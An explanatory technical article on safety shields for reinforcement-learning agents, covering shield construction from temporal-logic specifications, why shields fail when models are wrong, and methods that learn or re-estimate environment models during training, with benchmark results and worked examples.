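# Updating safety shields and their specifications while a reinforcement-learning agent is training

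## What a shield is and why it may need to change

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over time. To learn which actions lead to high rewards, the agent must try some whose consequences it does not know, which is called exploration. If the agent controls a delivery drone, exploration can destroy the drone. Designers can subtract reward for dangerous actions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties do not guarantee safety, even after the agent has stopped exploring.

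A shield is a program, separate from the agent, that allows only actions that leave the agent able to keep following a stated safety rule. Roboticists call a similar program a safety filter. Engineers usually compute a shield once, before training starts, from a model of the environment and a formal statement of the rule, called the specification. The model or the specification can be wrong, and the environment can change after the shield is computed. Engineers then have to replace the shield while the agent is running.

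The usual model of the setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$ with a starting state, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function $R$. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts without knowing $P$. Whoever builds a shield needs some knowledge of $P$, but it can be far from complete.

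### Which rules a shield can enforce

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the construction that later work starts from and illustrates it with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The agent has to learn when to open the valve to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way that is unknown beforehand. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

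They write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "if": $G$ for "at every step from now on", $F$ for "at some step", $X$ for "at the next step" and $U$ for "until". So $G(\text{level} < 100)$ forbids overflow. The formula

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

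means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

All of these are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in $P$. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in $P$. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) offers a practical test: a run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable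 point. By contrast, no finite part of a run can show a violation of the liveness property "the variable eventually equals 3", because the variable could still equal 3 later. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, as when "the drone eventually arrives" becomes "the drone arrives within 30 minutes".

This matters because a shield works by blocking, and a liveness property, unlike a safety property, has no definite step to block. A shield that forces the good thing to happen may interfere too early because, as Könighofer and colleagues note, the agent might have got there by itself. For liveness, a shield can instead keep the agent out of states where the good thing has become impossible, such as a drone being in mid-flight with too little battery to reach its destination.

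### From the rule to the allowed actions

An algorithm then translates the formula into a safety automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states. The automaton reads the run one step at a time, and each step consists of an observation and an action. Some of the states are safe, and a run obeys the rule if and only if the automaton never leaves them. For the valve rule, the states need to record little more than the valve's position and how long ago it last changed.

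The environment model is another automaton over the same observations and actions. It can be very coarse. The tank model tracks the water level and ignores the heater, because heating does not affect overflow. The environment model also contains no probabilities, only what can and cannot happen. It must allow every run that the real environment can produce. It may allow other runs too, but this makes the shield more cautious.

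Alshiekh and colleagues then combine the two automata into a game. Each position pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the model. The environment player picks the next observation, and the agent player responds with an action. Treating the environment as an opponent means an inflow of 2 litres per second counts as possible however rarely it occurs. The agent player loses if the rule automaton leaves its safe states while the environment has stayed within the model.

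Solving the game means working backwards from the losing positions. Call the set of those positions $\text{Attr}_0$. At each round, add every position where the environment has some observation to which all the agent's answers lead into the set so far:

$$\text{Attr}_{i+1} = \text{Attr}_i \cup \{\, g : \text{for some observation } l, \text{ every action } a \text{ has } \delta(g,l,a) \in \text{Attr}_i \,\}$$

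Here $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the position that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes $\text{Attr}_i$ as the set of positions from which the opponent can force a violation in at most $i$ steps. If the agent moves first, as in the version by Könighofer and colleagues, a position joins the set if, for every action, some environment reply leads into the set. Because the game is finite, $\text{Attr}_i$ eventually stops growing as $i$ increases. The positions still outside it form the winning region $W$, and the computing time grows linearly with the size of the game.

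The shield is then a lookup. In position $g$, after observation $l$, it allows only the actions $\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}$.

The tank game has 602 positions, most of them winning. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. The rules don't state this limit. It follows from them through the backward computation, where all the planning ahead happens. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flow out, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because the tank can lose 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed.

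Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more actions than it must. For every blocked action, there is some MDP, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which taking that action would create a chance of violation that no later behaviour could remove. A shield is called permissive if it allows many actions and conservative if it allows few. Theirs is as permissive as the model allows, so a vague model results in a conservative shield.

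### Before the agent's choice or after it

In the learning loop, the shield can act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. However, when a post-shield replaces the agent's proposed action, it is unclear which of the two actions should be credited with the reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield sent to the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalizing the rejected action, but they warn that even then the final policy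 may contain unsafe actions. A post-shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

### What a fixed shield guarantees

If its premises hold, a shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, from the first step of training to the last step of deployment, and that there is always at least one allowed action. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how well it performs. The proof is by induction. The agent starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and every position there has an allowed action for each possible observation.

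The model must allow everything the environment can actually do, though it may also allow things the environment cannot do. The observations must be accurate too, and no shield can ensure that a vision system has recognised an obstacle. The specification must express what its writer intended, because the shield enforces only the formula as written. Finally, the agent must start inside the winning region, because that is the base case of the induction.

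Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In *Seaquest* the shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same. The premises held in these settings. For the grid worlds, for example, the researchers built the shields from an exact model of the grid. The results are good, but they cannot show what happens when a premise fails.

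If the environment does something that the model rules out, the game used to construct the shield moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as won for the agent's side whatever happens next. This is reasonable for the proof, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In practice, every action is allowed from then on, so the shield stops protecting the agent just when the evidence shows that the model was wrong. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that, for its own kind of shield, the original specification no longer determines what the shield should do once the environment violates an assumption.

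Many later shields keep the probabilities and tolerate a small risk, because in a windy city no drone has a winning region in the absolute sense. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot p_{\min}(s', h-1)$$

where $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest probability of a violation within the next $h-1$ steps that any policy could achieve from $s'$. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, the shield falls back on the least risky ones, which keeps the agent moving but gives up the threshold.

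Even with a perfect model, the shield can let the total risk exceed its threshold. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of states, each with a harmless action and a risky one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The shield's threshold is also 0.1, over four steps. It allows the risky action at every step because the agent could always play safe afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times in a row has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

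### What an update can change

Computing the shield once is still normal practice. The software library that Pranger and Könighofer released in June 2026 calculates and stores all the risk values before training, because the calculation can require a lot of computing power. Another reason to keep the shield fixed is that the standard argument that learning converges depends on it. But Könighofer and colleagues, several of whom helped develop shielding, list keeping guarantees in a changing world as one of the field's open problems.

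An update replaces the shield in force by another, computed from different inputs, and the replacement can go more or less deep.

An update to a shield can replace its environment model, including which states exist and which moves lead where. The method in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with no model. It infers an automaton from the agent's experience so far and regularly rebuilds the shield from that automaton while training continues.

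A smaller update changes only the numbers in the model and keeps its structure. These numbers may be probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, re-estimates the MDP and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. The numbers may also be bounds on unknown physical quantities. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields whose bounds improve with new observations, while the safety condition itself may not change.

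The remaining possibility is to rewrite the specification, which includes the rule the agent must keep and, in some specifications, the assumptions about the environment on which the rule depends. Sometimes this is the only change that works. Georgescu and colleagues discuss a mine pump that has to run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present. The original specification assumes that the two never coincide. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements, even with better numbers.

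Whichever input changes, the new shield is only as good as its inputs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that its shields can be combined with methods that adapt the model, giving provable safety if there are formal guarantees on the model's accuracy. That is a demanding condition, and even if it holds and the updated model is exactly right, the update can still fail.

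### The submarine

Suppose a submarine is at depth 10 and can rise one level per step, so it needs 10 steps to surface. It has 12 units of oxygen, and in the model the crew uses 1 unit per step. The rule is that the oxygen must not run out under water.

The winning region is easy to work out by hand, starting from the bad states, which are those below the surface with no oxygen. The first round of the computation adds to these the states with 1 unit left at depth 2 or more, because even rising at once leaves the submarine under water with no oxygen. The next round adds those with 2 units at depth 3 or more, and so on. A state with depth $d$ and oxygen $o$ is therefore winning exactly when $o \geq d$. At depth 10 with 12 units, the submarine is safe and could surface with 2 units left. The shield would let it dive one level further, to depth 11 with 11 units, but from there it would allow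 only rising.

Now suppose the true rate is 2 units per step. The submarine needs 20 units and has 12. If it heads straight for the surface, it runs out after 6 steps, at depth 4.

The error shows up after one step of rising, when the gauge reads 10 instead of the 11 that the model predicted. (A shield built exactly as Alshiekh and colleagues describe, with the gauge among its observations, would now be in its paradise state and would allow the submarine to dive.) Suppose an engineer immediately installs a corrected shield, computed from the true rate. Its winning region is $o \geq 2d$. The submarine is at depth 9 with 10 units and needs 18, so the corrected shield has no safe action to offer. Installing it before the first step would not have helped, because depth 10 with 12 units was already a losing position, which the old shield had counted as safe.

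Every state with $d \leq o < 2d$ is likewise winning under the old model but lost under the true one. At depth 10, this covers 10 to 19 units. Outside this band, the same correction works. For example, a submarine at depth 6 with 12 units that switches shields and rises at once reaches the surface just as it uses its last unit. Whether the correction works depends on the state at the moment of the switch, which the old shield allowed the submarine to reach.

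Georgescu and colleagues trained agents on *Seaquest* with a shield that assumed a constant rate of oxygen use. In the test environment, oxygen drained twice as fast once it had fallen to a set level. Agents under the unchanged shield had met the requirements in every training episode, but they met them in no test episode.

One could build the shield for the faster rate of oxygen use from the start, but then a submarine with 12 units could never go deeper than 6, and this limit would be unnecessary if the rate is really 1. One could instead measure the rate near the surface, where a mistake does little harm, but this works only if the rate is the same further down. Relaxing the rule would let the shield permit an action, but the crew would still run out of oxygen at depth 4. A proof that the new shield is correct therefore does not show that the agent is safe, because a correct update can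 come too late.

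## Building the shield from the agent's own experience

The engineer in the submarine example had a model to correct, but designers often have none. They can send actions to the system and observe its responses, but they don't know the rules that determine those responses. Dynamic shielding, the method of Waga and colleagues, is meant for such black boxes. It learns a model from the agent's own runs and rebuilds the shield as more runs accumulate.

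Only the environment model comes from data. The designers still write the specification and decide what the shield can observe. In one experiment by Waga and colleagues, a simulated robot has to stay off a roadway. The shield receives facts such as whether the robot is on the roadway and whether a traffic cone is to its left, which the researchers compute from the colours of certain pixels in the camera image.

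### From recorded runs to an automaton

At each step the program records an input and an output. The input consists of the agent's action and the environment's move, such as the amount of water that flowed into the tank. The output is what the shield observes afterwards, including whether the undesired event happened. The method assumes that the same sequence of inputs from the start of an episode always gives the same output, so any randomness must come from the environment's moves, which the program must be able to observe.

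The program then arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree. The root is the start of an episode and each edge is an input, so runs that begin with the same inputs share a path until their inputs differ. Because the tree represents only the recorded runs, a shield computed from it alone could only stop the agent from repeating the exact sequence of inputs from a run that had ended badly.

The RPNI algorithm (for "regular positive and negative inference") builds an automaton by merging nodes of the tree. It starts at the root and takes the nodes with the shortest input sequences first. It compares each node with the states it has already accepted and merges it into one that is compatible, meaning that the merged automaton would still reproduce every recorded output. When two nodes merge, the nodes that follow them under the same input merge as well. A node that is compatible with no accepted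 state becomes a new state. The resulting automaton is usually much smaller than the tree and can contain loops, so it makes predictions about runs that never took place.

This automaton replaces the hand-written environment model in the safety game, which the program then solves in the usual way.

### Leaving room to explore

Without changes, this construction would stop the agent from exploring. If the agent has never tried an action in some state, the automaton has no transition for it. In the standard game, that action then cannot stay in the winning region, so the shield forbids it. Waga and colleagues therefore add an extra state that counts as safe and send every unseen transition there. The shield still blocks an action if any recorded environment response to it leads to a violation, regardless of where unseen responses might lead.

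Because the shield counts the unknown as safe, it cannot block any kind of danger until the agent has met it at least once. The extra state also has no exits, so after an unseen transition the shield allows every action until the episode ends, much as a fixed shield does in its paradise state.

RPNI itself also needed a change, because it merges two nodes unless the data contradict the merge, and early in training there are few data to do so. Waga and colleagues allow a merge only if the agent has tried the same long sequence of inputs from both nodes and got the same outputs. In an invented example, a robot starts in a hall and makes three runs, which give the tree below. Each line contains an action and the sensor reading that followed it.

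```
hall
├─ left: corridor
│   └─ forward: tiles
│       ├─ forward: FALL
│       └─ left: room
└─ right: corridor
    └─ forward: tiles
        └─ left: room
```

Both corridors lead to a tiled landing at the top of some stairs. The robot has fallen down the stairs on the left but has never gone far enough on the right to fall. From each corridor it has gone forward and then left, with the same readings each time. If two shared steps are enough evidence, the algorithm merges the corridors, and the two landings merge with them. The merged landing has an edge marked "forward: FALL", so the new shield blocks the step onto the right-hand stairs. Without the merge, the shield would treat that step as safe because the robot has never taken it.

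The original RPNI would also have merged the hall with the left corridor. The robot has tried only left and right from the hall and only forward from the corridor, so nothing contradicts the merge. The merged automaton predicts that going forward from the hall leads to the top of some stairs. Suppose the door ahead opens into a storeroom with a tiled floor and no stairs. When the robot enters, the shield blocks its next step forward, although that step is harmless. The stricter rule keeps the hall and the corridor separate because they have no sequence in common.

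The stricter rule makes such mistakes rarer but can't rule them out. If the robot goes forward from the hall, then left, and finds a room there, the hall and the corridor share two matching steps and still merge. The shield now blocks the obvious way to discover the error, which is to walk forward in the storeroom. The block remains unless some permitted action produces a reading that contradicts the merge.

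How long the shared sequence must be depends on how training is going. It has to be longer than

$$\text{MinDepth} = \min\left(\frac{\lceil L_{\max} - \bar{L} \rceil}{\bar{L}},\; 5\right)$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\bar{L}$ is the average length so far. If episodes can last 100 steps and end after 20 on average, the threshold is 4. Once the average reaches 50, it is 1. Early crashes keep episodes short, so the algorithm typically starts out cautious about merging and becomes bolder as the agent survives longer. Waga and colleagues chose this formula for their implementation and leave a closer study of it to future work.

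### Safe in the limit

The safety theorem gives the same guarantee as a fixed shield if the learned automaton abstracts the real system. This means that for every input sequence that can occur in the real system, the automaton has a path with the same output.

It is hard to get an automaton that satisfies the premise, because the premise is false if even one possible sequence is missing from the automaton. Early in training, some possible sequences are still missing, and the shield counts them as safe.

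RPNI finds a correct automaton once the data include a characteristic set, a collection of runs rich enough to determine which nodes to merge. But the agent collects its data under the shield, and Waga and colleagues acknowledge that the shield's interference can keep the data from ever including a full characteristic set. They argue that safety doesn't require a full one. If the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, and if episodes are long enough to reach every state, the data will eventually contain a characteristic set for the part of the system that the shield lets the agent explore, and from then on the shield will block every unsafe action.

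The guarantee holds only in the limit. Waga and colleagues don't say how many steps it takes for the agent to become safe, or bound the number of violations before then. The argument also no longer applies if the agent settles on a policy and stops trying some of the allowed actions, as it may. A shield that is safe in the limit is not necessarily permissive, since the block in the storeroom could stay forever without making anything unsafe. Finally, the argument requires an environment that doesn't change. If it changes during training, the same inputs can produce two different outputs, which RPNI assumes never happens.

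### Seven benchmarks

The method does not bound early violations, so its practical value depends on how many it prevents. Waga and colleagues compared it with plain reinforcement learning and with safe padding, an earlier technique that also learns a model during training and keeps the agent at a distance from known dangers. They trained 30 controllers with each method on each of seven benchmarks, for between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. The table shows the average number of training episodes with an undesired event.

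| Benchmark | Undesired event | Plain training | Safe padding | Dynamic shield | Reduction against plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterTank | tank empty or full, or valve switched too often | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 91% |
| GridWorld | robot hits a wall or another robot | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 20% |
| CliffWalk | agent steps off a cliff | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | 68% |
| Taxi | taxi breaks down after hitting walls | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | 99.6% |
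| SelfDrivingCar | car hits a wall | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 12% |
| SideWalk | robot enters the roadway | 374 | 428 | 273 | 27% |
| CarRacing | car leaves the road and keeps spinning | 180 | 141 | 42 | 77% |

The dynamic shield had the lowest average in every environment, but the size of the benefit varied greatly. With it, the self-driving car still hit a wall in more than 5,600 episodes. In SideWalk, the averages differed by about 100 episodes, but the standard deviation between runs was 386 without a shield and 314 with one. The difference could therefore be due to chance.

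Safe padding mostly did no better than plain training. It treats each observation as a separate state, so it rarely applies what it learned in one place to another. It also counts a state as safe only if every action there is safe. As a result, it often finds no safe action, and the agent then explores as if unshielded.

In CarRacing and Taxi, the shield enforced a stricter rule than the one used to count violations. It tried to prevent the car from staying off the road for several steps in a row, which tends to come before a spin, and the taxi from touching walls at all. Someone had to know these warning signs beforehand. The researchers also removed all randomness that the shield could not observe, for example by fixing the racing course. The benchmarks therefore satisfy the method's main assumption, and the results don't show how well the method works when such randomness is present.

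On most benchmarks, controllers trained with the dynamic shield performed as well as those from plain training or better. In Taxi, every test episode was free of undesired events, against 57% with plain training. The shielded controllers did worse in GridWorld, where the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07 and the share of safe test episodes from 80% to 73%, and in SideWalk, where the reward fell from 0.93 to 0.67. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield generalised too far from past failures and blocked useful exploration, as in the storeroom problem.

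The method also lengthens training, mainly because RPNI has to search through many possible merges. The largest increase was in SelfDrivingCar, where the shield added about two and a half hours to a training run that otherwise took 14 minutes. In CarRacing, which is already slow to simulate, it added 81 minutes to a run of about two hours.

### Learning the probabilities as well

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, drop the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. They learn an MDP's states and transitions as well as its probabilities, whereas other methods re-estimate only the probabilities on a known transition graph.

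Training proceeds in rounds, and the shield allows every action in the first. After each round, the IOALERGIA algorithm builds a prefix tree from all runs so far and records how often the agent took each edge. It merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what followed them, then converts the counts into probabilities. The test seldom finds a difference when there are few observations, so scarce data make merging more likely, whereas they make it less likely in the method of Waga and colleagues.

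The shield computed from this MDP looks $h$ steps ahead and assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action, as the shields of Pranger and Könighofer do. But its threshold is relative. It blocks an action whose probability of staying safe is less than $\lambda$ times that of the safest available action. Tappler and colleagues set $h = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so if the safest action has a probability of 0.8, the shield allows any action with a probability of at least 0.76. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has a move, even when every move is dangerous.

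During training, the shield treats an action that the agent has not tried in a given state as leaving that state unchanged, and therefore as harmless as staying put. For the final shield, which stays in force after training, Tappler and colleagues propose treating every untried action as a violation. The agent no longer needs to explore by then, so blocking untried actions is much less of a drawback.

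The experiments tested the training procedure on 24 grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles, in three layouts of eight sizes each. Each experiment had 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes and was repeated 30 times. The shield's observations were the type of terrain and whether any neighbouring tile was a pit, so it mainly had to learn how the terrain moves an agent that slips.

In the layout where the direct route runs over slippery tiles beside pits, the shield made no difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still failed to reach it consistently after 30,000 episodes. Results were similar in the layout where walls and pits block the shortest path, and the shield helped greatly in the largest world. In the remaining layout, where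 agents could choose between a slippery shortcut and a longer, safer path, shielded and unshielded agents performed almost identically. The shield also made some results less predictable. In the largest world of the first layout, the number of falls still varied widely between shielded runs at the end of training.

Tappler and colleagues found that, in the layout with walls, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. In small grids, the model had more states than there were tiles, and the agent could learn just as quickly without the shield.

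None of this comes with a safety guarantee at any point in training. IOALERGIA converges to the true model as the number of observations grows without limit, but nothing is proved for finite data. Tappler and colleagues state that their method cannot enforce absolute safety, because the agent must experience some violations before the model can include them.

### A neural network in place of the automaton

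Both methods need a manageable number of distinct observations and actions. A car with continuous steering and 32 distance readings almost never encounters exactly the same situation twice. For such systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the automaton with a neural network that estimates how similar a situation is to past failures.

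The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without a shield. The program then labels a state-action pair unsafe if a crash followed immediately, and safe if it led to the goal or was the first step of an episode. It leaves out all other pairs as inconclusive. A network learns to compress each labelled pair into a short list of numbers, so that pairs with the same label are close together and pairs with different labels are far apart.

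When the agent proposes an action, the shield compresses the new pair and finds the five nearest labelled ones. It accepts the action if at least $K$ of them are safe, with $K$ initially set to 4. Otherwise it generates a grid of alternative actions, keeps those that pass the same test and picks the one for which the agent predicts the highest reward. If no alternative passes, the agent takes its original action.

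After the first 1,000 episodes, the network stays fixed and only $K$ changes. The program raises $K$ if the crash rate over the last 3 episodes is more than one standard deviation above the average over the last 25, and lowers it if the rate is more than one standard deviation below. This makes the shield stricter or laxer without adding to what the network has learned about the environment.

In simulated driving tasks with obstacles, Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer violations than the competing methods, averaged over five runs. Their main graphs start at episode 1,000, after the unshielded phase, but they report that total violations including this phase were also lower than for a competing method that penalised crashes from the first episode. The shielded car took longer routes and earned less reward, but the gap nearly closed when they doubled the time limit. A training run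 took 12 to 24 hours, compared with 3 to 5 hours for the other methods.

It is less clear that adjusting $K$ adds much protection. Bethell and colleagues varied the lengths of the two time windows in one of the tasks. $K$ changed about 116 times per run with one setting and about twice with another, but there were about 50 violations with the first and 55 with the second, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the protection seems to come from the fixed network.

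None of the paper's four theorems limits the number of crashes. The central one bounds the probability of misjudging a pair by $\exp(-c^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $c$ is the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe pair after compression and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random noise in the compressed values. The proof assumes that this noise is normally distributed and that, without it, a new pair would always lie closer to pairs of its own kind by the full distance $c$. The second assumption is much of what one would want to prove. The other theorems concern how the bound improves with more varied data and how much the shield reduces reward.

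Even judging every pair perfectly would not produce a winning region, because the labels mark only the last action before a crash as unsafe and the program discards the steps that led up to it. If a car is already going too fast to stop, the shield can recognise the danger in time only if the situation happens to resemble the last step before an earlier crash.

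## Re-estimating the probabilities behind a shield

Designers often know what can happen in an environment but not how often. A floor plan, for example, shows which tiles a robot could slide onto but not how likely it is to slide. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study this situation in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They give the program the graph of the MDP, which is its states and every transition with a probability above zero. The program estimates the probabilities while the agent trains, and from time to time it replaces the shield with one computed from the latest estimates.

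Knowing the graph is a big advantage over automata learning, because the shield can account for dangers the agent has never met. However, somebody has to supply a complete graph, and the environment must not change during training.

One could also collect the data first and compute the shield once. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, learns a model from samples, builds a shield from the model and then trains the agent under that shield. Brorholt and colleagues object that such a procedure ignores safety during data collection. This matters if the agent collects the data in the real world.

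### The rule and its fallback

Like the shields of Pranger and Könighofer, this one allows an action if the risk of a violation within the next $h$ steps is at most a threshold, here called $\theta$. In terms of $p_h(s,a)$, the probability of staying safe for those steps after action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is $p_h(s,a) \geq 1-\theta$. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one:

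$$\{a : p_h(s,a) \geq \max_{a'} p_h(s,a') - \kappa\}$$

Brorholt and colleagues set $\theta = 0.05$, $\kappa = 0.01$ and $h = 100$. If the safest action has only an 80% chance of staying safe, the fallback allows every action with at least a 79% chance.

The rule does not count risks the agent has already taken, so the total risk of an episode can exceed $\theta$, as it did in the chain of risky actions described earlier.

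### Three estimates of one probability

Computing $p_h$ requires transition probabilities. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways to estimate these from counts, and Brorholt and colleagues adopt three of them. Suppose a robot trying to cross a slippery tile either gets across or slips, and the true probability of slipping is 10%. It has slipped twice in 20 tries so far.

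The simplest method produces a single number, called a point estimate. If an action has $m$ possible outcomes and the agent has seen a given outcome $c$ times in $N$ tries, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{c + w - 1}{N + m(w-1)}$$

The constant $w$ keeps the estimate from becoming extreme when there is little data. Brorholt and colleagues use $w = 10$, which is equivalent to adding nine imaginary observations of each outcome. For the tile, this gives $11/38$, or 29%. The estimate would be 10.4% after 2,000 tries and 200 slips, and it is 50% before the first try because the imaginary observations are evenly split.

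A point estimate does not show how much data lies behind it. The other two methods produce a lower and an upper bound for each probability, and an MDP with such bounds is an interval MDP. One way to get the bounds is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true value. It puts a margin of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

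on either side of the point estimate. Here $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance of error for one transition. To get it, the program divides the accepted chance of error for the whole model, $\delta$, by the number of uncertain transitions. Brorholt and colleagues set $\delta = 0.1$. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, $\delta_T$ is 0.0001, so after 20 tries the margin is 50 percentage points and the interval for slipping runs from almost 0 to 79%. After 2,000 tries the margin is 5 points. A margin of 1 point would take about 50,000 tries, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tries.

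These intervals are wide because all of them must contain the true MDP's probabilities at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) derive a shield with a high-probability safety guarantee from such intervals in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their guarantee is for one fixed dataset, and every re-estimate adds a new chance of error.

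The remaining method, linearly updated intervals, starts from a rough interval and gives it a weight, as if it rested on a certain number of earlier observations. New data then pull both bounds towards the observed frequency:

$$\underline{p}' = \frac{n\,\underline{p} + c}{n+N}, \qquad \overline{p}' = \frac{n\,\overline{p} + c}{n+N}$$

The weight $n$ has a high and a low setting, initially 10 and 5. The program uses the high setting if the new frequencies lie within the current intervals and the low setting otherwise, so that contradictory data count for more. After each update, both settings grow by the number of new observations.

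If the interval for the tile starts at 0 to 100%, the 20 tries narrow it to between 7% and 40%. Suppose the robot then slips 12 times in another 20 tries. This 60% rate lies outside the interval, so the low weight applies, and the new interval runs from 30% to 49%. The new interval extends beyond the old one, so the method can correct an early mistake. Suilen and colleagues note that an interval can also become wider after such a conflict.

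Linearly updated intervals narrow much faster than Hoeffding's, and faster than the data justify. After a single update with 2,000 tries and 200 slips, the interval for the tile would run from 10.0% to 10.4%, but chance moves the observed frequency by about 0.7 percentage points either way in a sample of that size. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the interval would contain the true 10% only about 30% of the time. The method has no statistical guarantee for finite data, although all three estimates converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

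### Robust and optimistic shields

An interval does not determine which of its values the shield should use. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action that leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, in an application where up to 20% is acceptable. A robust shield uses the worst value, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the best value, 10%, and allows it.

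In the computation, the robust shield picks the worst probabilities at every transition along the way:

$$p_h(s,a) = \min_{T} \sum_{s'} T(s')\, \max_{a'} p_{h-1}(s',a')$$

The minimum is over all probability distributions $T$ whose probabilities lie within the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. Unsafe states have the value 0. The optimistic shield replaces the minimum with a maximum. As more data narrow the intervals, the two shields become more alike.

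This also means that the strictness of a fixed $\theta$ changes. As a robust shield receives more data, the worst case usually improves and more actions pass. Galesloot and colleagues saw this when they shielded an existing policy. On some benchmarks, the shielded policy did worse with more data because the shield let through more of the existing policy's poor choices. They had chosen a $\theta$ that worked well for small datasets and kept it for large ones.

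### Updating while the agent trains

The program of Brorholt and colleagues combines three tasks in one loop: learning a policy, estimating the model and computing the shield.

1. It sets all counts to zero and computes an initial shield from the resulting estimates.
2. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it takes the action that its policy rates highest among those the shield allows.
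3. The environment moves to a new state. The program uses the result to improve the policy and adds the transition to its counts.
4. Every $u$ episodes, it re-estimates the model from all counts so far, computes a new shield and puts it into force.

By default, $\varepsilon$ is 5%, $u$ is 1,000, and the shield is robust with linearly updated intervals.

Brorholt and colleagues found that this loop can fail to produce accurate probabilities and a good shield, because a cautious shield prevents the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. If the agent has rarely tried an action, the action's interval is wide and its worst case is bad. The shield blocks the action, so the interval stays wide even if the action is safe.

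A robust shield does not distinguish between actions that have often led to harm and actions that look dangerous only because the agent has hardly tried them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey of MDPs with uncertain probabilities, uses the term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty that more data can reduce. The shield blocks the rarely tried actions even though more data would be most useful for them.

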